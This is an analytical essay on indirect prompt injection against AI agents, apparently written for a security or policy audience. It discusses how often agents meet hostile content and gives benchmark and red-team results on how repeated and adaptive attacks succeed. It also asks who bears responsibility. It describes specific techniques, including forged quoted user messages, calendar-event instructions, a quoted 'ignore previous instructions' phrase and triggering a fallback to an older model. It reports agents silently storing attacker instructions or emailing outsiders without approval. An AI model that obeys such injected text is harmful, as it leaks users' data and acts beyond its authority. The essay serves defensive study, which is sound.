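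The lack of confirmed losses is also stronger evidence against some kinds of harm than others. Users would probably notice and complain if an agent sent 5,000 dollars to a stranger, but they might never find out that it had passed on an address from a personnel file, since the Radware attack showed the user nothing.

This reply shows that the crawls cannot settle how often agents meet hostile content. Hidden attacks on mailboxes may be common, or they may be as rare as those on web pages, and one campaign of unknown size is not enough to tell. The sceptic is right that the attacks counted so far are rare, but nobody has good figures for the attacks most likely to do harm.

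### Three senses of "ordinary"

Some of this disagreement is about what "ordinary" means. Hostile content might be called ordinary because a single agent meets it often, because a large fleet of agents is certain to meet it, or because a designer can foresee it.

Current evidence does not show that an individual agent encounters hostile content often. An agent that reads the general web could work for months or years without encountering an injection, and would probably see many pranks before an attempted theft. Frequent encounters are more plausible for agents that judge strangers' submissions, but this is an inference from incentives, not a measurement.

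There is much stronger evidence that a large fleet of agents is certain to meet hostile content. A million agents reading 1,000 pages a day would meet about 8,000 injections daily, or about 80 if the true rate were a hundred times lower. The conclusion therefore holds despite most doubts about whether crawled pages resemble the pages that agents read. A company that runs a million agents has to deal with hostile content every day, while a person who uses one may never see it, so they can look at the same rate and reasonably disagree about whether such content is ordinary.

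Designers can foresee hostile content almost regardless of how often agents meet it. Greshake and colleagues described indirect injection in 2023, before agents with real mailboxes and payment cards were common. Hiding text from people while showing it to machines is an older practice. Walsh (2026) points out in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* that website owners used white text on a white background to influence search engines 25 years ago, and that the same trick has now appeared in a US court filing.

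Companies that build agents say that they expect these attacks to continue. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that the problem is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on." Unit 42 put a notice at the top of its article asking AI agents not to follow the commands it quotes.

An *operating environment* is the range of inputs and conditions that a system's makers can expect it to meet in use. A company that deploys a million agents can expect some of them to meet hostile text today, so such text belongs to its product's operating environment even if most individual agents never encounter it. Foreseeability without this fleet calculation would be a weak reason to call hostile text ordinary, because designers can foresee many things that will almost never happen. The company can foresee that somebody will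 try to manipulate its agents, but not the exact wording they will use. Radware's researchers succeeded by changing their wording until it worked.

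## Why rare failures matter when someone is looking for them

Suppose an agent that sorts email mishandles one message in 100,000. If those failures happen at random, a user who gets 50 messages a day will see one every five and a half years, on average. But an attacker who finds a message that causes a failure can send it the next day. The victim's risk then depends on how often the agent fails on that message, which may be every time.

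The attacker can also reuse the message. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic points out that one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes compromises every agent that falls for it while summarising the mail. Accidental failures would have to happen separately to each user to do the same damage.

### Average case and worst case

*Average-case reliability* is how often a system works on the inputs that turn up in normal use. If P(x) is the probability that input x turns up and f(x) is the probability that the system fails on it, the average-case failure rate is the sum of P(x) × f(x) over all inputs. A weakness adds to this rate in proportion to how often people run into it, so a developer can make a failure unimportant by this measure by making it rare.

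*Worst-case reliability* depends on the largest f(x) among the inputs an attacker could supply. P(x) doesn't matter, because the attacker chooses x. An agent that fails every time on one input in a million, and never on the others, has an average-case failure rate of 0.0001% and a worst-case failure rate of 100%.

Nobody can measure the worst case directly, since that would mean trying every possible text. Testers instead look for the most damaging input they can find, and the true worst case is at least that bad. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, conclude that a test can never prove a defence robust, and that at best testers try hard to break it and fail. They argue that a defence should be judged against the strongest possible attacker, who designs the attack around the defence and has plenty of computing power. Cryptographers already judge their systems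 this way.

### What repeated attempts add

Most attackers fall somewhere between these two cases. They cannot try every text, but they can try more than once. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, n of them all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
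|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65.1% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker needs 693 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once. Making that many attempts by hand would take a lot of work, but an attacker can easily automate them.

Real attempts are often not independent, meaning that the result of one can have a bearing on the next. Suppose ten companies use the same agent, and one company's set-up always falls for a certain attack while the other nine never do. The average success rate is 10%. If an attacker picks one company at random and tries the attack ten times, the formula for independent attempts gives a 65% chance of at least one success. The true chance is 10%, because every attempt on the same company has the same result.

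The formula can also give too low an estimate, because attackers learn from failed attempts, as Radware's researchers did from their first messages. In jailbreak testing by the firm Promptfoo on GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model, the success rate rose from a baseline of 4.3% to 78.5% when the attack could continue over several turns of conversation, according to VentureBeat.

### The Gray Swan benchmark

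Much of the public data on repeated attempts comes from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that Gray Swan ran with several AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios, competing for a share of $40,000 in prizes.

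In one scenario, a user asks an agent to check for urgent emails. The contestant controls part of a marketing email in the inbox, and has to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary. In 34 of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's final answer gave the user no sign of the attack.

Contestants succeeded 8,648 times. Their success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more capable models were only slightly more resistant, if at all. Contestants kept succeeding at a roughly constant rate throughout, so they were not running out of attacks that worked. Some strategies worked in 21 of the scenarios and on models from several developers.

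These rates divide the successes by all attempts, including many that contestants never submitted for judging. Of the 67,634 attempts they submitted, 12.8% succeeded. Both calculations are valid, but a reader who sees "attack success rate" without the denominator could be off by a factor of four.

Gray Swan has since turned attacks from its competitions into a benchmark. The version Anthropic reported in September 2026 has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan chose because they worked on several models. In the scenarios, agents write code, call tools, or operate a computer by looking at its screen and moving the mouse. Anthropic gives the probability that an attacker succeeds within 1, 10 and 15 attempts. The last column below applies the formula to the single-attempt rate.

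| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts | 15 attempts if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% | 8.6% |

Opus 5 resisted attacks over 15 attempts better than it would have if the attempts were independent. Rounding does not explain the gap, since even a single-attempt rate of 0.35% would give 5.1% over 15 attempts. The attempts must be correlated, most likely because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Successes are then concentrated in the easy scenarios, and many attempts on the hard ones fail. Even so, an attacker with 15 attempts was twelve times as likely to succeed as an attacker with one.

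Fable 5.1 appears to fit the formula, but its row is based on five successful attacks in 7,124 runs, too few to tell whether attempts on it are correlated. (The last column uses the unrounded rate, 0.07%.) Most of the successes came in scenarios where the agent operates a computer through the screen. In those scenarios, an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts 4.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use.

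Other developers' models did much worse. Attacks on the best of them, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, succeeded within 15 attempts 9.2% of the time, and for most of the rest the rate was between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan ran the tests, but the comparison comes from Anthropic, whose own models top it. The comparison is also uneven in ways that could favour either side. The Claude models ran without Anthropic's specific protections against injection, while Gray Swan reached the other models through their public services, which may have had such protections. Anthropic left out models that contestants had targeted in the competitions, because attacks written for those models would make them look worse than the others.

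Anthropic's September figures are for a model that is one version old, because the company released a successor on November 9 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

### Why a fixed list of attacks misleads

None of the 1,804 attacks was written with Fable 5.1 as its target. A real attacker would adapt the attack to the model.

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, using attacks tuned to each defence. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. In one method, a language model proposed changes to an attack, a program scored the results, and the best versions went into the next round. Against most of the defences, more than 90% of the attacks succeeded.

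Two of the defences change the prompt, one by marking the trusted text and the other by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. Attacks from a standard set succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, adapting the attacks raised the success rate from 2% to 96%. Adapted attacks also got past three of four detection filters more than 90% of the time and past the fourth 71% of the time.

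Keeping a defence secret helped only a little. A defence called MELON runs the agent a second time with a dummy task and flags an attack if the agent makes the same tool calls. The attacking program got past MELON 76% of the time without information about how the defence worked, and 95% of the time with that information.

Nasr and colleagues explain that developers often build a defence around known attacks and then test it on similar ones. In most uses of machine learning, a system that fits its training examples too closely is still somewhat useful because many new cases resemble the old ones, but an attacker looks for cases that don't. Many of the successful attacks also avoided looking malicious by presenting what the attacker wanted done as a step that the user's own task required, much as Radware's email did.

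Nasr and colleagues held an attack competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the participants together found a successful attack in every case, while the search program did so in 69% of cases. This compares a large group with one program, so it does not show that a typical person would beat the program.

Nasr and colleagues tested whether an attacker could beat each defence, but deliberately did not measure the resources this would take. They assumed the attacker had plenty of computing power, and let the attacking program see how confident a filter was that it had found an attack. They still consider filters worth having because filters stop some unsophisticated attacks.

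They also describe a kind of training with a better record, at least in image recognition. Developers generate new attacks against the model while they train it, instead of using a fixed stock. Even this protects only against the kinds of attack that come up in training. OpenAI now does something similar with an automated attacker called GPT-Red. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in tests built on GPT-Red, Astra's defence against indirect injections succeeded 99.79% of the time, up from 96.23%. The failure rate therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, about one-eighteenth of what it had been.

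That is a large improvement, but the figure is an average per query, and it comes from an attacker closely related to the one Astra trained against. At 0.21% per attempt, 100 independent attempts would have a 19% chance of at least one success. For jailbreaks, OpenAI also publishes a worst-case measure, in which the model passes only if it withstands all n attempts. Astra still did better than earlier models on this measure when OpenAI tested it with attackers kept out of training. OpenAI has retired two older injection tests because recent models had saturated them.

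### The Shade coding tests

Anthropic cites the warning by Nasr and colleagues in its system card and supplements the benchmark with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan. Shade improves its attacks through search, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and advice from human testers. In the coding tests, it makes 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Anthropic reports results with and without its *probes*, which check tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them.

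Gray Swan has built two versions of Shade for coding and trained the stronger one for longer and on more varied attacks. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded, then how many of the 40 scenarios had at least one successful attempt. All the models could reason at length before acting.

| Model | Older Shade | Older Shade, with probes | Stronger Shade | Stronger Shade, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
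| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26%, 31 | 2.05%, 18 | 56.87%, 38 | 12.80%, 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70%, 31 | 2.42%, 20 | 86.87%, 40 | 34.09%, 39 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68%, 27 | 0.39%, 11 | 90.93%, 40 | 18.21%, 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3%, 7 | 0.09%, 5 | 19.47%, 36 | 15.76%, 35 |

Without probes, Opus 5 withstood more than 97% of the older attacker's attempts but less than 10% of the stronger one's, though nothing else had changed between the tests. Opus 5 looked safer than Fable 5.1 under the older attacker and much less safe under the stronger one. In June, Anthropic had reported that Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 with looser safeguards, had the best result yet seen on Gray Swan's benchmark. Three months later, the stronger version of Shade succeeded in 86.87% of its attempts on Fable 5.

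The probes are the clearest example of why the average and the worst case need separate figures. On Fable 5.1, they cut the stronger attacker's success rate from 56.87% to 12.80%, which helps greatly against someone who tries once. But an attacker with 200 attempts still succeeded in 36 of the 40 scenarios, compared with 38 without the probes.

Probes did more against the older attacker, and its results clearly show the correlation between attempts. If its 2.05% success rate against Fable 5.1 had applied equally to every scenario, 200 attempts on each would have broken about 39 of the 40. Instead, 22 scenarios withstood all 200 attempts, and every success came from the other 18.

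### When a different model answers

None of the failures counted against Fable 5.1 in the coding tests came from Fable 5.1 itself. Anthropic's products include classifiers, programs that look for requests involving dangerous work in areas such as hacking or biology. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5.1, an older model answers instead. Coding tasks often trigger the hacking classifier, and Claude Opus 4.8 then answers.

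In the stronger Shade test, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of the requests, and attacks succeeded on an estimated nine in ten of those. Fable 5.1 answered the other 2,826, and no attack on those succeeded. In the older test, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests, and attacks succeeded on 9.77% of those. Fable 5.1 answered 369, and none of the attacks on those succeeded.

Testing the model alone would have missed this problem. Fable 5.1 might have scored nearly perfectly, while Opus 4.8 often did the work for people using the product for coding. The classifiers are meant to stop people from misusing a powerful model, but by passing work to an older one, they made it easier for a third party to manipulate the agent. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers affect one another. Until it succeeds, an attacker who knows about the switch has a reason to try to trigger it.

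Fable 5.1's clean record in these tests is also weaker evidence than it looks. The classifier filtered the requests before they reached Fable 5.1 and may have diverted the most dangerous attacks. Gray Swan also trained the older version of Shade against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged on the new ones. If it did the same with the stronger version, neither version was trained against Fable 5.1, and an attacker that was could well do better.

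Switching models did no harm on the Gray Swan benchmark. Opus 4.8 answered 23% of the runs, and one attack in 1,653 succeeded against it, a rate of 0.06%. The rate was 0.07% for the runs that Fable 5.1 answered. Opus 4.8, the older model, therefore resisted almost every attack from a fixed list, but very few from an attacker that had trained for the scenarios. The two tests use different scenarios, which may explain part of the difference but is unlikely to explain all of it.

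### Screens and browsers

Shade was far less successful against agents that operate a computer through its screen. Only 2 of its 2,800 attempts on Fable 5.1 worked (0.07%), and one of those came through the older model. The two successes were in different scenarios, so an attacker with 200 attempts at each scenario got through in 2 of the 14. Five attempts worked against Opus 5, all in the same scenario. Opus 5 therefore had a higher failure rate per attempt than Fable 5.1 but fewer vulnerable scenarios, although Anthropic regards the difference in rates as noise. Fable 5 had a failure rate of 2.50%, with successful attacks in six scenarios. The probes made no difference to Fable 5.1's results here.

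Anthropic built 110 scenarios to test agents that use a web browser, and allowed ten attempts at each. Professional testers had developed the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7. With the protections off, 29 of the 1,100 attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded (2.64%), across ten scenarios. In 21 of those 29, an older model had taken over from Fable 5.1. Older models took over in only about 16% of all attempts. Attacks succeeded in roughly 12% of those, compared with less than 1% of the attempts that Fable 5.1 handled itself. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and found that all were in low-severity scenarios.

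Anthropic then repeated the test with "auto mode", which combines the probes with a second classifier that blocks potentially dangerous actions. No attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded. This is the Fable 5.1 result closest to what a user with every protection switched on would experience. But it is the kind of result Nasr and colleagues distrust, because the attacks were a fixed set from work on an older model. An attacker who had practised against auto mode might have found a way past it.

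### How much help the attackers had

These tests give attackers advantages they often lack in practice. Anthropic calls the Shade tests' conditions deliberately permissive because the attacker trains on the same scenarios it will face and gets 200 attempts at each. Real attackers usually do not know how their target has set up its agent, and each failed attempt raises the chance that somebody will notice. Anthropic treats the stronger Shade as a stress test and does not expect real attackers to match it.

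In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, contestants could read the whole conversation before writing an attack and knew exactly which action they had to bring about. A real attacker would first have to find out things like which tools the agent has. The researchers therefore also describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn, not as an estimate of how often attacks succeed in the world.

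This objection holds for an attacker who leaves instructions on a web page and waits. The attacker does not know what a visiting agent is doing, cannot see why an attack failed, and may get only one attempt at each visitor. The relevant figure is therefore the single-attempt attack success rate, which for Fable 5.1 was about 0.1% even with attacks that had already worked on other models. Each user's risk is therefore small, though a company running many agents may still see incidents.

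The objection is weaker when the target is a product that anyone can buy. An attacker can open an account, fill a mailbox with messages like the victim's, and try attacks until one works. The product's developer might see the failed attempts, but the victim won't, because they happen in the attacker's own account. By the time the attacker writes to the victim, the attack may have a fair chance of working.

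The competition also made some things harder for attackers than they would be in practice. An attack that worked but left a trace in the agent's answer usually counted as a failure, even though a thief who already has the file may not care. Contestants had only one turn to influence the agent, unlike the persistent manipulators in Sinha and colleagues' simulated city.

The cost of searching for an attack that works is probably a better reason to expect fewer successes than the laboratory figures suggest. Nasr and colleagues give a defence little credit if a cluster of computers can defeat it in a day. But the fake documentation site that Zscaler found asked each agent for three dollars, so a long search would pay only if the same text worked against a great many agents. A single success might justify the search if it yielded one company's personnel records.

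## Whether "an attacker made it do that" is an excuse

Suppose an attacker spends weeks finding an email that can manipulate an AI agent, sends it, and gets one company's personnel records. When the company asks what went wrong, the agent's developer answers that an attacker made the agent do it, which is true but may not excuse anybody.

### The argument in four steps

The argument against accepting the excuse runs as follows.

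1. People deploy agents where hostile content is foreseeable.
2. The right test of a system is how it behaves in the conditions where people deploy it.
3. An outside cause excuses a failure only if it falls outside those conditions or would have defeated any reasonable design.
4. Therefore, the mere presence of an attacker excuses nothing.

A manipulated agent, or the people who built or run it, may still have a good excuse, but they have to show more than that someone attacked it.

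This numbered version is a reconstruction, since no source discussed below states the whole argument, though several assert or deny parts of it. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) comes closest. It starts from Promise Theory, a way of analysing systems made of independent parts, whose basic rule is that no part can make promises on behalf of another. Burgess derives from this rule a "Downstream Principle" that whoever receives something decides whether to accept it and is responsible for that decision. He applies the principle to each step of the agent loop. The model is responsible for how it answers a prompt, and the agent is responsible for acting on the answer. If a tool returns lies, the agent is responsible for rejecting them, and the agent's owner has the ultimate responsibility.

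The Downstream Principle is too strong to replace premise 3. Burgess holds receivers responsible because they are free to refuse, but an agent can refuse a lie only if there is some sign that it is a lie. Applied strictly, the principle would make an agent that obeys a thief using its user's stolen password as responsible as one that obeys a stranger's web page.

Premise 3 depends on the difference between explaining a failure and excusing it. An explanation identifies the failure's cause, while an excuse gives a reason not to hold the failure against somebody. If a bridge collapses in a gale, the gale explains the collapse. It excuses the engineer only if it was far stronger than the site's records suggested, or too strong for any affordable bridge to withstand. If such gales come every winter, "the wind did it" is still the correct explanation, but it is no excuse. The comparison is generous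 to developers in one respect, because attackers, unlike wind, look for weak points.

Premise 1 is the least controversial. A company that runs many agents can foresee hostile text even if a single agent seldom encounters it. In a March 2026 letter to the US standards agency NIST, Anthropic called the open web "an unusually adversarial environment for an agent". Anthropic also wrote there that most attackers still make more money from phishing and ransomware, and that it drew its list of threats from its own research rather than from observed incidents. But people can foresee a threat before it is common. The premise has exceptions, such as an agent that reads only files its user wrote.

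### Who is being excused

An attack on an agent could be an excuse for at least four parties. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, calls security a shared responsibility and divides the duties among developers, deployers, users and tool providers. The table leaves out tool providers and adds the model.

| Candidate | What it controls | What a valid excuse would mean |
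|---|---|---|
| The model | Its response to what it reads | The failure is no evidence that the model is unreliable |
| The developer | Training, built-in safeguards, warnings to customers | The developer could not reasonably have built it better |
| The deployer | Permissions, monitoring, the decision to use an agent at all | The deployer set it up with reasonable care |
| The user | The request, and often the permissions | The user had no reason to expect trouble |

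Filling in the first row requires deciding whether the failure should change our expectations of the model, not whether a model can deserve blame. Usually it should change them, because the attacker's email exploited a weakness that was already there. The model would probably have responded the same way to the same email a week earlier.

Some writers excuse the model. The Next Web's *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* (2026) describes four pieces of security research from July and concludes, "In each case the model behaves," placing the fault in what surrounds the model. That fits one of the four findings well. Manifold Security found that any browser extension could forge a click in Anthropic's Claude for Chrome and make it read the user's email. The software never checked whether a click was real, so the model received what looked like an order from its own user.

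The description fits two of the others badly. In one, researchers sent an agent a carefully written email, and more than half the time it saved the attacker's instructions to its long-term memory without telling the user. In another, ten tainted training examples were enough to make a model write code with a hidden security hole. A model that stores a stranger's orders or writes insecure code is not behaving well, whatever the cause.

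*AIjacking Goes Beyond Prompt Injection* takes the opposite view. It objects that the term "prompt injection" suggests a well-behaved AI corrupted by bad outside content, and argues that AI follows its user's goals, an attacker's goals or its own "all the same". The paper is right that part of the weakness is in the model, but "all the same" is an exaggeration. Claude Fable 5.1 resisted nearly all the attacks in Gray Swan's benchmark, so it evidently does not treat an attacker's goals like its user's.

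In a February 2026 dispute, a developer used this excuse. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* describes an attack by the security company LayerX on Claude Desktop Extensions, which let Anthropic's model use programs on the user's computer with the user's full privileges. The researchers put instructions in a calendar event and asked Claude to check the latest events and "take care of it", and Claude ran the instructions. LayerX gave the flaw the maximum severity rating and estimated that it affected 50 extensions and more than 10,000 users.

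Anthropic declined to fix it, saying it "falls outside our current threat model". A threat model is the list of attacks a maker undertakes to defend against. Anthropic pointed out that the victim must have chosen to install the tools and given them permission to run without asking. LayerX's Roy Paz replied that AI providers do not see themselves as responsible for their users' security.

Anthropic's point about permissions has some force, because a user who turns off confirmation steps has removed a protection. But it does not show that the attack was unforeseeable. Strangers can send calendar invitations, and Anthropic distributed the extensions through its own marketplace. A maker that leaves an attack off its list decides who bears the risk, but does not change how likely the attack is. Anthropic's letter to NIST a month later also weakens the case for leaving this risk with the user.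 Anthropic wrote that the user never sees the malicious content in an indirect injection, and that the agent has no reliable way to tell it from legitimate tool output.

Banks are having a similar argument about payments made by agents. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Bank of America is limiting agents' access to consumer deposits until it has worked out who is ultimately liable for payments that AI authorises. Banks have another motive for such limits, since agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more interest. *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* (Collins, 2026) reports that major banks are telling customers that they are on their own if an agent "gets hacked or makes a mistake".

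Banks remain accountable when their own agents fail, according to Mick McNeil, whose company sells banks a system for controlling their agents (Constantin, 2026, *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail*). A bank can accept this and also hold customers responsible for their agents, if responsibility goes to whoever chose the agent and decided what it could access. The customer may still have a complaint against the agent's developer.

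Users can sometimes prevent a failure with one sentence. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) tested agents on 100 email threads with no attacker involved. Each thread combined an authorised internal task with a request to write to an outsider, which the user had not approved. With no explicit rule about outsiders, GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that external messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two.

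It would be harsh to blame a user who left that sentence out. Most people would not think of it, and a developer or deployer could include it in the agent's standing instructions for all users.

### Attackers who can always try again

Premise 2 may set a standard that nobody can meet. The conditions of deployment include attackers who can keep trying, and the stronger version of Shade eventually succeeded in almost every coding scenario. In 2025, Schneier on Security's *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* said that no agentic system was secure against such attacks. If every agent fails the standard, it cannot help anyone choose between them, and it seems unfair to blame a developer for failing it.

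But premise 2 does not require an agent to withstand unlimited attempts. Bridge engineers choose how severe a storm to design for and accept the risk of worse ones. The equivalent for an agent is a limit on how often attacks succeed and how much harm each success can do.

If 1,000 hostile emails a year reach a company's agents and 0.1% of them work, the company should expect about one successful attack a year. If the agents can only draft replies for a person to send, that attack will probably produce a strange draft. If the agents can send any file to anyone, the attacker may get the company's personnel records. A model that is good enough to draft replies may therefore not be good enough to send files on its own.

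David C advises organisations to assume that the worst outcome is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. If a system cannot tolerate the risk that remains after every precaution, he writes, it may not be a good use for a language model. Constantin quotes McNeil making a similar assumption: "No vendor can honestly promise to catch every injection". McNeil has a product to sell on that basis, but he treats the impossibility as a reason to design for failure, whereas a developer who cited it only after an attack would be making an excuse.

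OpenAI says it aims to keep dangerous actions and transfers of sensitive information from happening silently or without safeguards. A product can meet that standard even when an attacker has fooled the model, as long as the user gets a chance to stop the action.

These replies save premise 2 as a test of whether a system is fit for a job, but they do not show that somebody is at fault whenever a system fails the test. If no available steel can span a strait, nobody is to blame for the weakness of steel, but that weakness does not by itself excuse the person who decided to build the bridge.

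### What a reasonable design would have stopped

Premise 3 relies on the phrase "any reasonable design", and nobody has settled what that means for agents. The law firm Foley & Lardner says it is still unclear whether failing to test a model against these attacks would count as negligence, fall under product liability or come under laws not yet written.

The best argument for excusing manipulated agents comes from Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, though they do not present it as one. They imagine someone emailing an agent to request a travel refund and claiming that the department head has approved it. The agent should go ahead if the claim is true but not if it is false, and an agent with no way to check sees the same email in both cases.

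The agent acts on the email with some probability *q*, which is the same whether the claim is true or false because the two cases look identical. It therefore carries out the attack with probability *q* when the claim is false, and blocks a legitimate refund with probability 1 − *q* when the claim is true. If *q* is 0, the agent is safe from this attack but never pays a legitimate refund. The two error rates always add up to 1, so lowering one raises the other by the same amount.

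The proof applies only to claims that the agent cannot verify, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say that what an agent can verify depends on the deployment. An agent might ask the user, look the claim up in a company record, or require cryptographic proof of who sent a message. They add that each check covers only some claims, while attackers can keep inventing new claims. They expect such ambiguity to become more common as agents become more autonomous.

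This condition means that the proof can excuse the model without excusing the designer, an inference that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian do not draw. The model had to decide on the evidence it had, but the designer chose what that evidence would be. If the company keeps its refund approvals in a database and nobody connected the agent to it, the agent's inability to check the claim is a design fault.

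Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* attributes language models' overconfidence and eagerness to please to training choices. It blames deficient engineering for their lack of an "interruption reflex", the habit of stopping when something seems off. Resistance to injection, it says, requires fundamental advances in AI science. Only vulnerability to injection could therefore give a developer much of an excuse, because the developer could have done something about the other weaknesses. But the weaknesses are hard to tell apart after a failure, and the article says nobody knows how much of the problem is inherent in language models and how much comes from their training.

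Designers have options even while the science is unsolved. The article suggests training a drive-through ordering agent narrowly on food orders and having it pass anything else to a manager. David C mentions a rule that a model processing somebody's text drops to that person's privileges. Under that rule, an agent reading a stranger's email could do only what the company would let the stranger do. "Any reasonable design" in premise 3 should therefore include designs that give the agent less access or leave the job to a person.

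This reading could make premise 3 too strict. The company could always have prevented the harm by not using the agent, so no attack would ever excuse anyone. The burden of a precaution has to count as well. Anthropic argues in its letter that if a person must approve every action, much of the benefit disappears and the person might as well do the task. That is a good reason not to require approval for every email an agent opens, but a poor reason to let it pay somebody for the first time without approval, because such payments are infrequent and a mistake may be impossible to reverse.

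Common practice is an unreliable guide to what is reasonable. David C recalls that SQL injection peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on SQL but few had dealt with the risk. Better defaults came only after a decade of breaches. A website owner in 2010 could truthfully have said that most other sites were just as exposed. David C fears that developers of AI applications are about to repeat the pattern.

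### Blaming the agent and blaming the attacker

An attacker can be fully guilty even if the system he exploited was defective. Some people will object that focusing on the agent lets the attacker off, but that would be true only if there were a fixed amount of responsibility, so that any share given to the developer came out of the attacker's. A burglar who walks through a door with a broken lock is fully guilty of burglary, and his guilt doesn't make the lock any less defective.

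Burgess holds that everyone who makes their own decisions is responsible for them. An attacker who decided to send an email is therefore responsible for sending it, just as the agent's owner is responsible for how the agent received it. Burgess also warns that attempts to push responsibility back to whoever supplied something end in frustration. This might seem to support the objection, but the supplier is still responsible for supplying it.

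How much of a failure the attacker caused matters for repairs. But the agent's defect may be just as serious even if the agent would never have failed without the attacker. In many cases, the defect is also the only part of the problem that anyone can act on. The police may never find whoever planted an instruction on a web page, but the developer can start work on the model the same day.

### Four cases on a scale

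The excuse gets stronger as it becomes harder for the agent, and then for the people who built it, to tell the attack from a genuine request. The four cases below are ordered from weakest excuse to strongest. No author cited above ranks attacks this way.

A crude attack might be a public web page that tells any visiting AI to ignore its instructions and send the user's files to a stranger. Schneier on Security gives the example of a drive-through customer who orders a burger, then tells the agent to ignore previous instructions and hand over the contents of the cash drawer. According to the article, language models comply, but commercial models now rarely obey such commands.

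That progress weakens the excuse. Developers have known about this attack since 2022 and can train against it, so an agent that still falls for it has a defect that its developer should have found. A deployer who chose an old or untested model to save money shares the fault. The user, who may only have asked for a summary, has a good excuse.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 4,200 pairs of emails in good business English, each claiming that the agent had permission to do something. The emails in a pair were identical except for one clause. In one version, the clause claimed an authority that the user had never given, for example by saying that company policy allowed the assistant to send acknowledgements. In the other, it might say only that an automated reply would be fine. Two filters designed to catch injections could barely tell the versions apart, if at all.

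The false claim is not a good excuse for the model, because the user in the test had asked only for a summary, and the agent should not have sent anything whether or not the claim was true. Llama 3.3, an older open model, sent an email in 54.0% of cases with the claim and 49.8% without it, a difference of about four percentage points. A version of Llama specially trained against injections did worse, at 88.2% with the claim and 85.1% without it.

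The refund email is different because the user does want the agent to act on approvals, genuine approvals do arrive by email, and the agent has to judge whether this one is real. If nothing in the message or the agent's other sources showed that the approval was fake, the attack begins to excuse the model. The designer still has to explain why the agent could pay out on a claim nobody had checked.

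The number of tries behind an attack is a poor measure of how hard it was to foresee. A long search is therefore a weaker excuse than it looks, even though no designer can anticipate every wording. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had one AI model write emails to make an assistant send a message without the user's permission. The attacking model knew the assistant's standing instructions and had up to 45 tries in each of 150 scenarios, split into three separate runs of 15. It succeeded in 96.7% of cases, compared with 0.67% for unrefined emails.

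The attacker's first email already worked in 61.4% of cases, so most of that gain did not come from persistence. The most common trick was to forge an earlier message from the user and quote it in the email. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had recognised an unrefined email as an injection, but it mistook the forged quotation for the user's own instruction. Anyone who has forwarded an email knows that the quoted text can be edited, so a designer could have foreseen this attack without running any tests.

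A developer has a better excuse when an attacker's search ends in something that careful testing would probably have missed, such as an odd wording that works for no obvious reason. Careful testing now includes running a similar search before release, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with their automated attackers. If a developer has done this, told customers how often attacks still succeed, and limited the damage one successful attack can do, it has a real excuse for the attack that gets through. The failure still counts against the model, because the same wording may work again.

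Deployers can sometimes catch such an attack while the attacker is still working on it. David C advises them to log failed tool calls, because attackers will probably need several attempts to get it right. A company that ignored a week of these failures has little excuse. The logs do not help against an attacker who practised on an account of their own.

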